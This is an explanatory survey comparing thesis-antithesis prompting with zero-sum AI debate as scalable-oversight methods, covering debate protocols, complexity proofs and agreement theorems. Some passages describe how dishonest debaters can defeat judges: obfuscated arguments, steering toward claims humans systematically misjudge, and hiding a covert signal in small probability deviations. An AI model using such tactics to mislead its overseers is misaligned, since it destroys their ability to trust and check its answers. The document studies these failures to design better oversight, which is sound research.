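# Thesis-antithesis prompting and adversarial debate as ways to get truthful answers from AI

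## Two ways to make a model argue both sides

Thesis-antithesis prompting and zero-sum debate are two families of methods for getting truthful answers from a language model. Both have models argue against an answer before anyone relies on it. In thesis-antithesis prompting, a model states a position, argues against it, and then combines the two sides into a new answer, called the synthesis. In zero-sum debate, two models argue before a human or AI judge, and whatever one model gains, the other loses.

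Both methods address the difficulty of checking a model's answers. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and the person or program checking an answer may know less about the subject than the model does. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can do some tasks themselves, so a model can learn those by imitation. There are other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, that a person cannot do but can recognise when done well. On the hardest tasks, a person may miss a flaw in the model's answer even when the model explains it. Another system could point out the flaw, but then somebody has to check the criticism, which can also be flawed, and so on. This is part of what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when the supervisors are scarce or less capable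 than the system.

### Thesis, antithesis, synthesis

The simplest way to get a second opinion from a model is to ask it to review its answer, but this often stops producing changes. *Self-reflecting Large Language Models* (Abdali, Solodko and colleagues, 2025) reports that once a model has settled on a confident answer, it makes no meaningful revisions in later rounds. Dialectical prompts are meant to prevent this by requiring the model to raise an objection.

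Abbasloo (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, prints a complete set of such prompts. They run as follows:

1. The model receives the question and writes an answer with its reasoning. This is the thesis.
2. Another copy of the same model receives the question and the thesis. Its instructions are to challenge the answer and the reasoning even where they are valid, and to suggest what might be a better final answer. The suggestion need not be correct. This is the antithesis.
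3. The copy that wrote the thesis receives the antithesis, under the description of comments from another agent, and updates its own answer. The update is the synthesis, and it is the output.

Abbasloo designed this sequence to test how well models reason under challenge. Other versions aim to improve the answer, and they differ in how strongly the antithesis must oppose the thesis. Abdali and colleagues tell the model to imagine somebody who has noticed a defect in the view, write an opposing view that corrects it, and then write another that unifies the two. The unified view becomes the next thesis, and the cycle repeats. Candussio (2026), in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, also uses a thesis, antithesis and synthesis, but in the antithesis the model only has to check whether the thesis is right, and why, and the synthesis need not be a compromise. In all of these methods,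 the same model argues and settles the argument, and it faces no penalty for a weak antithesis.

The triad of thesis, antithesis and synthesis comes from the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, and Heinrich Moritz Chalybäus later popularised it, as Schuff, Adel and Vu note in *Thought Flow Nets* (2021). G. W. F. Hegel, who usually gets the credit, described his method as three "moments" (understanding, dialectical and speculative). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hegel’s Dialectics* (2016), he rejected forcing its stages into triads.

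Machine learning researchers began borrowing from Hegel a little before the prompt-only methods described above appeared in the mid-2020s. Schuff and colleagues attached a small trained network to a question-answering model. The network estimated how correct the current answer was, and the system then adjusted the answer to raise that estimate.

### Zero-sum debate

Irving and colleagues proposed the other route at OpenAI in 2018. Their game has five steps:

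1. Both models see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and all the statements, and picks a winner. The judge's instructions might be to choose whichever model gave the most useful true information.
5. Each model tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so one model's gain is the other's loss.

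A payoff is the number a player tries to maximize. A two-player game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so any change in outcome that helps one player hurts the other.

A common variant gives the debaters different jobs. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes a solution and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge rules only on the proposer's solution. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) attaches payoffs to a similar arrangement. It samples the judge eight times and gives the proposer a payoff *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic 1 − *r*. Six votes for the proposer would therefore give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. These payoffs add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing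 either debater's best strategy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) uses the same scheme in its proofs, except that *r* is the probability of a favourable verdict instead of a share of votes.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hope that at every equilibrium of the debate game, both models tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This hope depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They offer an idealised argument for the claim from complexity theory, and otherwise treat it as something to test in each setting.

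The judge does not have to be able to answer the question. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good, but can ask another copy of the program for a countermove, then for a reply to that, and so on to the end of the game, and then count the score. Most work on debate assumes a judge like this, who is less capable or less informed than the debaters.

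Experimenters usually test whether opposition helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) attributes 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts it analyzed to the judge's inability to extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In another 14%, the judge accepted the consultant's answer even though no plausible evidence supported it.

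Nearly everything that follows also depends on whether a model is prompted or trained. Prompting puts instructions in the text a model reads and leaves the model itself unchanged. Training runs the model many times and adjusts its internal parameters so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more likely. Irving and colleagues intended debaters to be trained through self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself. Once trained, the model can answer the question without a debate. Kenton and colleagues train their debaters against a judge whose parameters stay fixed, while Elasky and colleagues only prompt theirs. In a prompted debate, the reward is at most a sentence in the instructions, so a prompted critic is more like an antithesis than the language of games suggests.

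### Is 1,001 prime?

Suppose a model answers that 1,001 is prime because it is odd, its digits add up to 2 (so 3 does not divide it), and it does not end in 0 or 5. These reasons are all true, but they only rule out 2, 3 and 5 as factors, and the next prime, 7, divides 1,001. A complete check by trial division would test every prime up to 31, the largest prime below the square root of 1,001.

In consultancy the judge reads this argument and nothing else, and every line of it survives inspection.

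In a debate, a critic also reads the proposer's claim that 1,001 is prime, and gains if the judge rejects it. The critic writes that 1,001 = 7 × 143. To check this, the judge needs to know what a prime number is and how to multiply 7 by 143, which gives 700 + 280 + 21 = 1,001. The proposer gets 0 and the critic gets 1. A false factorization such as 17 × 59 would have failed the same kind of check, because it equals 1,003. Complaining that larger factors might exist would not have helped the critic much either, because the judge could not test that.

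If the critic can find the factor 7, a proposer who answers "prime" loses, while one who answers "not prime, because 7 × 143 = 1,001" wins. The proposer therefore does best by telling the truth at the start, and the critic cannot improve its own position. This is a small example of the equilibrium that Irving and colleagues hope for, and it depends on the critic's ability to find the factor. The number 1,009 is prime, so there is no factor to find, and a judge who can only multiply has to infer that it is prime from the critic's failure to produce one. That inference is only as reliable as the critic's ability to find factors.

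The dialectical version starts with the same thesis. The antithesis may well include the factorization 7 × 143, and then the synthesis will most likely be "1,001 is not prime". The model would then have reached the right answer without a judge and with little computation.

But a model told to oppose the thesis can do so without refuting it. It might object that the thesis tests only three small divisors and so fails to establish that 1,001 is prime. This objection is correct and useful. A model told to reconcile the two views could then write that 1,001 passes the basic tests and is probably prime, though only a fuller check could settle the matter. This synthesis keeps the wrong answer in hedged form, and somebody who reads only the synthesis cannot see that one more division could have refuted it.

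The method can also fail in the opposite case. If the thesis had been "not prime", Abbasloo's prompt would still have required the model to argue against it. The model could then have reached a wrong synthesis because of an objection it raised only to follow the prompt.

### Opposition, disagreement and decision

The example shows three differences between the procedures. The first is why the model objects. A model writing an antithesis objects because it was instructed to, and anything contrary satisfies the instruction. A trained critic is rewarded for winning, so it has a reason to look for the objection most likely to persuade the judge. That objection will tend to be true if the judge can check it, as with a multiplication, but otherwise it may be merely persuasive, so the reward doesn't guarantee honesty. Instructions and rewards can also conflict within a single experiment. Kenton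 and colleagues tried two prompts for their critic. The first told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, and the second told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Under both prompts, the critic's reward rose with the judge's rejection of the answer, so the first prompt told the critic to be fair while the reward still favoured winning.

Dialectical prompting also replaces the opposing positions with a synthesis, while debate presents both to a judge. Abbasloo describes a case in which GPT-5 answered a conceptual physics question wrongly, the antithesis gave the right answer, and the synthesis returned to the flawed reasoning of the thesis. Anyone who saw only the final answer would have missed a correct objection. The rules of debate discourage the two sides from converging. Irving and colleagues imagine two models arguing over a holiday destination,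 one for Alaska and the other for Bali. If the first model switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, it should lose, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. Dialectical prompting is meant to produce such changes. Under the rules of debate, the judge can reject a poor answer, but the debater gets no credit for repairing it.

The last difference is who decides. In thesis-antithesis prompting, the model that wrote the thesis also rules on the objection to it, whereas in a debate, a judge that wrote neither side decides. The number of models is a poor guide to telling the two methods apart. The proposer and critic in Kenton and colleagues' debates share all their parameters and differ only in their prompts and payoffs, while Abbasloo sometimes has a different model write the antithesis. A separate judge still has to check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges that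 treat the critic's statement as a claim to verify from judges that summarise it as testimony. A judge that summarises would note that the critic disputes the answer about 1,001, but might never multiply 7 by 143 to check.

### Debates that end in a vote

The name "debate" also covers a large body of work on multi-agent debate, which involves no game. Several models typically answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and then vote or agree. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this from debate before a judge, which matters because a good or bad result for one is weak evidence about the other.

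*Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) shows how much they can differ. In the system it describes, three agents look for security vulnerabilities in software. If their initial judgments differ, they discuss the evidence in rounds until all three give the same verdict. If they still disagree after the last round, the system reports that the code is not vulnerable, a default its designers chose because language models raise too many false alarms on this task. This is a consensus-seeking discussion in which no judge weighs the arguments, and its output, like a synthesis, omits any objections the models had along the way. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) compares both competitive and consensus-seeking designs with a hybrid called collaborative debate. In the hybrid, the models leave their disagreements on the record for a judge, as in zero-sum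 debate, but they are instructed to help the judge find the truth rather than to beat each other.

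## Proofs about zero-sum debate

A judge who can check only small steps can still settle a large question if two opponents choose which step to check. Researchers have proved several versions of this claim using complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Their proofs model debate as a game with exact rules and replace the judge with an algorithm or a black box that answers yes or no.

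### A game of two moves

A debate could be about the statement "there is an x such that for every y, (x or y) and (x or not y)", where x and y can each be true or false. The proposer claims that the statement is true, and the critic denies it. The proposer picks x, because a claim that begins "there is" needs only one example. The critic then picks y, because one counterexample refutes a claim about every y. The judge puts both values into the formula and checks whether it holds.

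The proposer wins by setting x true, since both brackets then hold whatever value the critic gives y. If the proposer set x false, the formula would reduce to "y and not y", which is never true, and the critic would win. Changing the formula to "(x or y) and (not x or not y)" reverses the result. This formula holds only if x and y differ, so the critic can always win by copying the proposer's value, and the statement is false.

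In both games, the side that is right can force a win. The judge checks only one combination of values, out of four here or 2^100 for a formula with 100 variables. The result reliably shows whether the statement is true only if both sides play well. For example, a proposer that set x false in the first game would lose while defending a true statement.

### Debate and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about how much a limited judge can settle in this game. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can solve, and NP contains those where it can check a supplied proof that the answer is "yes". PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Because the algorithm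 can reuse memory, it may run for an exponential number of steps, such as 2^n.

Each extra move in the debate lets the same polynomial-time judge settle a larger class:

| Moves by the debaters | Form of the claim | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge answers alone | P |
| One | There is an x such that... | NP |
| Two | There is an x such that for every y... | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | "There is" and "for every" in alternation | PSPACE |

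The theorem covers the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play reaches the right answer in polynomially many moves. The proof is short because it uses the standard result that any PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating statement ending in a condition that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The debaters then play the game described above.

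Irving and colleagues give counting primes as an example. Suppose the proposer claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). It must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to seven. If it correctly gives four for 0 to 7, it has to give three for 8 to 15, where there are only two. The critic picks the upper half, and the proposer splits that again, perhaps into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. After two more splits, the proposer has to claim that a single number, such as 15, is prime. The judge only has to check a few additions and that one number, and doubling the range adds only one more split.

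The theorem assumes a judge that runs in polynomial time and never makes a mistake, and two debaters with unlimited computing power. It holds at the game's equilibrium, where both debaters play optimally. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as only analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. Still, the theorem suggests that the strength of the models and their training, rather than the weakness of the judge, would in principle limit what debate can achieve.

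### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge might still have to read a very long debate, which would take a human a lot of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read from the question and the transcript to reach the right verdict.

One bound comes from a circuit, a network of simple logic gates with two inputs each. The proposer writes down the output of every gate. The critic either accepts the list or names a gate whose stated output does not follow from its inputs. If there are s gates, the judge reads log s bits (to base 2) to learn which gate the critic named, one bit for that gate's output and two for its inputs. The total is log s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of 1,048,576 (2^20) gates.

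If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log n bits, because a judge that reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. The paper's main theorem is that the problems a judge can decide by reading on the order of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that may depend on the question's length but not its content. Letting the judge make random choices does not reduce the number of bits it must read in this case.

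Like the 2018 work, these results assume all-powerful debaters, a judge that makes no errors, and an honest side that can force the correct verdict against any opponent. They also put no limit on the length of the transcript. In the example, the proposer has to write more than a million bits, although the judge reads only 23.

### Obfuscated arguments

The debaters' unlimited computing power matters a great deal. In the prime-counting debate, for example, the critic has to know which half of the range the proposer has miscounted. For large numbers, finding this out may take as much work as answering the original question.

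In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what can happen when the honest debater lacks this power. They had tested debate with human debaters and judges and had changed the rules to fix several problems, but they had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate. A dishonest debater could often build such an argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. When a proposer calls 1,001 prime, a critic can win by producing the factor 7. If the number is instead the product of two enormous primes, fast tests can show that it is not prime, but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest proposer can call the number prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that no range contains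 a factor. When the critic picks a range, the proposer divides it again. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which.

If there are d steps with q subclaims at each, a critic that guesses finds the error in one of every q^d debates on average, or one in a million with ten subclaims and six steps. As in the 1,009 example, the judge cannot treat the critic's failure as proof that the proposer is right. Barnes and Christiano thought this problem might be an important limit on both debate and amplification, a related method that also breaks questions into parts.

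### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* presents a debate method that avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring the proposer to write out every step. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is.

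In the simplest version, human judgements are always consistent. The proposer writes the full argument, the critic names one step as wrong, and the judge checks that step. The protocol also uses cross-examination, which exposes lies by questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot see one another's messages and checking whether their answers conflict.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the paper has a second version for noisy judgements. It works as follows:

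1. At each step, the proposer states the probability that the step comes out "yes", given the steps before it.
2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a fresh copy of the other. They add the two numbers and keep the fractional part, so that neither side controls the result.
3. The proposer records "yes" if the result is no larger than the stated probability, and "no" otherwise.
4. The critic can stop the debate at this point and dispute the probability.
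5. If it does, the judge collects many human judgements of that one step. The proposer wins if the share of "yes" answers is close enough to the stated probability, and the critic wins otherwise.
6. If the critic never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step decides it.

One of the paper's examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would agree about the flaw. If the critic objects, human raters need to check only that study, not the rest of the review. The proposer wins if about three quarters of them agree about the flaw.

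Small errors can still add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore applies only if changing every human judgement's probability by a small amount changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. Under this condition, the correct side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that probability. The number of human judgements grows with K² and doesn't depend on the number of steps. But even with K = 1, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million judgements for a single disputed step, which is too many to be practical.

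The guarantee holds only if the full argument exists in a form that a person could check by reading all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to requiring a programmer to document every part of a program so thoroughly that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. Some true answers may have no such argument of manageable length. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements accurately, and truth in the theorem means the average human judgement. Under these conditions, the equilibrium is strong because honesty wins whatever the opponent does.

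### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate returns to splitting claims into parts, so nobody has to write out the whole argument. The proposer, called the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, only gives probabilities for the subclaims and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then chooses which subclaim to pursue.

Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can state that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates imply that the main claim is false. To benefit, the prover has to find an estimate that is clearly wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. It cannot do that reliably because it does not know which subclaim is false either.

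The debate assigns rewards in rounds. The prover first answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The prover earns more the better its answer agrees with that estimate. It then splits the claim into subclaims and states whether the estimate was too high, too low or about right. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, and a fixed rule combines them into a new probability for the original claim. If this differs from the earlier estimate in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference and the estimator loses the same amount. If the prediction was wrong, the prover loses reward. The debate then moves to a subclaim the prover chooses, and in the last round human judgement replaces the estimates.

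This only works for arguments that are not too sensitive to errors in any of their parts, a condition called ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more robust argument.

For example, suppose that 400 of 600 studies support a drug, and the claim is that a majority do. At least 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong for the claim to fail. If a random 100 of them are wrong, each of the 400 has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the claim always fails, so ρ is 4. An argument of 50 steps that all have to hold is much more fragile. If exactly one randomly chosen step is wrong, each step has a 1/50 chance of being wrong, but the argument always fails, so ρ is 50.

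The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the definition of stability. The earlier preprint used conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others, while the corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true without knowing those answers. The difference matters when errors are correlated. If 100 studies share a method that has a 10% chance of being flawed, each study has a 10% chance of being wrong, but once one turns out wrong, the others are certain to be. The new definition bounds only the marginal probabilities, so a stable argument has to withstand such shared errors. Three of the paper's six authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the mistake.

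Completeness, one of the two halves of the corrected theorem, means that an honest prover can win. If the prover can answer all the subclaims and has a stable way of splitting the question, its expected payoff against any estimator is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate and ρ is the factor by which rewards grow each round. Because of this growth, the round in which a dishonest estimator is caught outweighs the prover's earlier losses.

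Soundness means that a dishonest prover does worse. For every prover, some estimator limits the prover's average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small allowance. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover can expect at least 1/256, while one that is right 60% of the time gets at most 0.6/256 plus the allowance. Soundness does not require stability, so an unstable argument can cause the protocol to reject a true claim but does not help a false one. The paper suggests machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument.

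The theorem assumes that human judgement is accurate in the last round and that the estimator has more computing power than the prover. How much more depends on the number of subclaims, q. The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is ten, so the result is mainly useful when a claim is split into only a few subclaims. The proof also gives no practical way to build the estimator. It shows that a small enough estimator exists by constructing one with a procedure that needs the true answers, so in practice the estimator would have to be found by training.

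The equilibrium is weaker than in doubly-efficient debate. It is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then chooses the best reply, so the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still reach a wrong verdict on a particular one.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

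In October 2026, Brown-Cohen and the three researchers who had corrected the theorem published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic two options after the proposer splits a claim. The critic can show that the argument is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case the proposer loses, or it can pick a subclaim and continue.

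Suppose a proposer claims that 66 of 99 papers support some assumption, where a majority would be enough. If there is no majority, at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false, so a critic that picks one at random has a better than 1/4 chance of finding a false one. If the proposer had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim would overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50. The rules let the critic object instead that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. For other ways of combining subclaims, calculating a quantity called fractional block sensitivity gives both ρ and the probability with which the critic should pick each subclaim.

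At every level, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim, so in a debate of depth d it catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this probability is at least 1/64, and 293 debates would catch the lie with at least 99% probability. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every final claim after three levels would mean checking 970,299 claims.

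The equilibrium is also better because honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. This guarantee applies to each individual question. Neither debater needs unlimited computing power, but an honest proposer must know a correct and sufficiently robust way to split the claim, and the human judge must be right about the final subclaim.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on such problems. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find the flaw. To do better, researchers would have to assume something about how human judgements relate to one another.

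Both protocols also require everybody to accept in advance a rule for combining the subclaims, and that rule can be wrong. Fifty papers that all use the same faulty dataset are much weaker evidence than fifty independent ones, yet a majority vote counts both sets equally. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate and similar methods may fail because they lack a good way of combining correlated evidence. Requiring stability limits the damage from shared errors but does not provide a way to weigh the evidence.

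### What else the judge learns

All of these theorems concern the verdict, but debaters can often reach the same correct verdict through different true statements, and their choice can affect what else the judge believes. In the caffeine review, for instance, a debater might give accurate reasons for leaving out each study but keep choosing reasons that make one drinks company look bad.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this freedom in the noisy version of doubly-efficient debate. The proposer has to state probabilities, but the judge accepts small deviations because it can only estimate the probabilities from samples. With K = 1, the tolerance is 1/600. A proposer who knows that the correct probability is 0.750 could therefore report 0.749 or 0.751 with little risk, and could choose between them based on a hidden fact unrelated to the question.

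They measure, in bits, how much what the judge sees of the debate reveals about the hidden fact. The amount grows with the square of the deviation, and it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds until there is nothing left to reveal. A deviation too small to affect the verdict can thus convey a good deal over a long debate. The proof covers only the information available to the judge, not whether a human judge would notice it or change a belief because of it.

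Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the critic also looks for deviations that persist over several rounds in a row. This makes the hidden signal harder to send but gives the judge more work, and it covers only the kind of signalling they studied. The result keeps the assumptions of doubly-efficient debate about computing power and human judgement, but adds a debater with a second aim that it will pursue as long as it still wins often enough.

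### Learning to win

A winning strategy may exist even if no model can learn it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that the literature has largely ignored this, although debate is a training method. They also think that worst-case problems in PSPACE are the wrong target. If a standard or quantum computer can efficiently simulate every physical computer, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of such problems. Its advantage is more likely to come from what it has learned about the world. For example, they say that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, probably succeeds because it has learned something about the proteins that nature produces.

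In this model, the debaters do not know the judge's standard at first and have to infer it from the verdicts. They never see the correct answers. The measure of success is the number of questions the proposer gets wrong.

A small example shows how the usual goal of winning can fail. A question has two possible answers, and the proposer supports its answer with one of two arguments, only one of which is sound. If it uses the sound argument, the judge gives the correct verdict whatever the critic replies, but if it uses the unsound one, the critic's reply decides the verdict. The critic always loses to a proposer that gives the right answer and the sound argument, so its worst-case result is the same for every strategy. By that standard, a critic that always agrees is as good as any other. With such a critic, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument wins every round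 and never changes either. If the starting answer and argument are chosen at random, this happens a quarter of the time.

The remedy in this case is to count only the losses that a critic could have avoided, called regret. A critic that minimises regret always opposes the proposer, who then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. But Lechner and colleagues give another example in which opponents who minimise regret are wrong in half of all rounds in the worst case, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that training with cooperating models deserves more attention.

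The comparison is weaker evidence against zero-sum debate than it first appears, because the cooperating debaters in the proof share the goal of giving correct answers. People who use debate to supervise a model they do not trust cannot assume it has that goal, and opposed payoffs are meant to make up for its absence. The example still shows that opposition can slow learning. The analysis sets no limit on computing power, and it covers worst-case performance over repeated rounds rather than an equilibrium between debaters who already know the judge.

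Lechner and colleagues also examine a judge who sometimes gives the wrong verdict. If the best cooperating pair would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, a judge who errs in k rounds can raise that number to the order of k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus a smaller term. The increase can be larger in debate because debaters learn only from the verdicts.

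### Judges who are wrong in the same way every time

Having a judge answer a question enough times, or having enough people answer it, averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* left open whether its theorems could hold if the judge is systematically wrong about some questions.

Debate can make such mistakes more harmful because the debaters choose what the judge sees. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and people reliably misjudge 1% of them. A random check would probably miss those ten steps, but a dishonest critic can choose one to challenge. The honest proposer then loses if it states the true result of that step, and if it predicts the human mistake instead, the mistake may carry through to the final answer.

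*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) formally models the human judge as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. M is the procedure built around the judge, including when it consults people and how it trains them. Justifying debate requires showing that M(H) is safe even though H is noisy and systematically wrong about some things. More samples average out the noise, but dealing with the systematic errors requires assuming a bound on them. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone would set that bound.

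Irving and colleagues already worried in 2018 that people would not give up a false belief they held before the debate. They suggested, among other things, taking a majority vote of several judges. If three judges each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all err on the same questions because they share a misconception, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and adding more judges does not lower that rate.

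Konstantinos Voudouris and co-authors discuss both problems. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, they point out that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unexpected ways, which makes it hard for a judge to know where to look. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes further work by Voudouris and colleagues on juries. They predict that larger panels will not help when the judges share a bias, and ask whether more varied panels, discussion between judges, or votes weighted by confidence would do better.

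They also argue that a judge should be assessed by accuracy on the claims that a dishonest debater could steer the debate towards, rather than by average accuracy. Experiments that assign each debater a position cannot measure this directly, because the debaters cannot search for the claims that the judge is most likely to get wrong.

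## Proofs about talk that aims at agreement

The theorems about zero-sum debate rely on a judge who checks a disputed step. Consensus-seeking discussion and synthesis have no such judge. The closest they have to a guarantee comes from economics, where researchers have studied since the 1970s what happens when honest people with different information share their beliefs.

### Why honest people should end up agreeing

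A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before seeing any evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. A Bayesian gets from one to the other by following the rules of probability exactly. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two Bayesians with the same prior must also have the same posterior if their posteriors are common knowledge. Posteriors are common knowledge when each person knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

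Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first. Alice and Bob each toss it once in private. Alice gets heads and gives a 2/3 probability that the next toss will be heads, while Bob gets tails and gives 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The proof starts with the set of situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge. Alice's possible observations divide this set into groups, and because her posterior is common knowledge, it has to be the same in every group. The probability of the event over the whole set is an average of these identical numbers, so it equals Alice's posterior and, by the same reasoning, Bob's.

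Stating a number once may not make it common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two Bayesians with the same prior will always reach agreement by taking turns stating their posteriors, if each has finitely many possible observations. An example from Aumann's paper shows how this can work even when one of them keeps repeating the same number. There are four equally likely cases, A, B, C and D, and a claim is true in A and D. Alice can tell whether the case is one of A and B or one of C and D. Bob can tell only whether it is D. The actual case is A.

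1. Alice says 1/2. Bob learns nothing, because she would have said 1/2 in any of the four cases.
2. Bob says 1/3, because A, B and C are all still possible for him. This rules out D.
3. Alice says 1/2 again. If the case had been C, she would now have said 0, so Bob can rule out C as well. He moves to 1/2, and they agree.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that for any n, there are examples where both people repeat the same conflicting numbers for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. A program that ends a discussion when the answers stop changing could therefore end it too early.

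### Agreeing without pooling information

Now suppose that Alice sees one fair coin, Bob sees another, and each has to say how likely it is that the coins match. Alice says 1/2 whether her coin shows heads or tails, and so does Bob. They agree immediately, and repeating their answers would not help because neither answer depends on what they saw. Yet together they have enough information to know whether the coins match. If Alice had said "mine is heads", Bob could have given the right answer.

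Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recognised that people can agree on a less informed answer than they would reach by sharing their information directly. They also showed that such cases have probability zero if the prior is picked at random. For example, if both coins land heads 51% of the time, Alice says 51% when she sees heads and 49% when she sees tails. Bob can then work out from her answer which side her coin shows, so he knows whether the coins match.

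This is not very reassuring in practice because it depends on exact numbers. If Alice and Bob round to the nearest 10%, they both say 50% again. Language models seeking consensus often exchange a yes or no, or a rough level of confidence, which can hide much larger differences.

The same thing can happen in software. Suppose one model reads a module that measures distance in feet, another reads a module that measures it in metres, and the program fails if the units differ. Neither model sees anything wrong with its own module, so if they only exchange verdicts, they may agree that the code is fine. If the first model mentions that its module uses feet, the second can spot the error. Exchanging reasons is therefore better than exchanging answers, though a synthesis or a vote can still drop a reason that seemed unimportant by itself.

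Applying these theorems to language models raises two further problems. Thesis-antithesis prompting usually has the same model read the same question twice, so neither side has private information to pool. The theorems also assume perfect Bayesians, who already know everything that follows logically from what they know, including that 7 divides 1,001. Much of the benefit of arguing with a model comes from reasoning it had not yet done, which a perfect Bayesian would not need.

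### When agreement does imply accuracy

In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner identify a condition that rules out cases like the two coins. They call two people's information substitutes if learning one piece is worth less to somebody who already knows the other. The extreme case is two people who have seen exactly the same thing. Information is complementary if each piece is worth more alongside the other, as with the coins.

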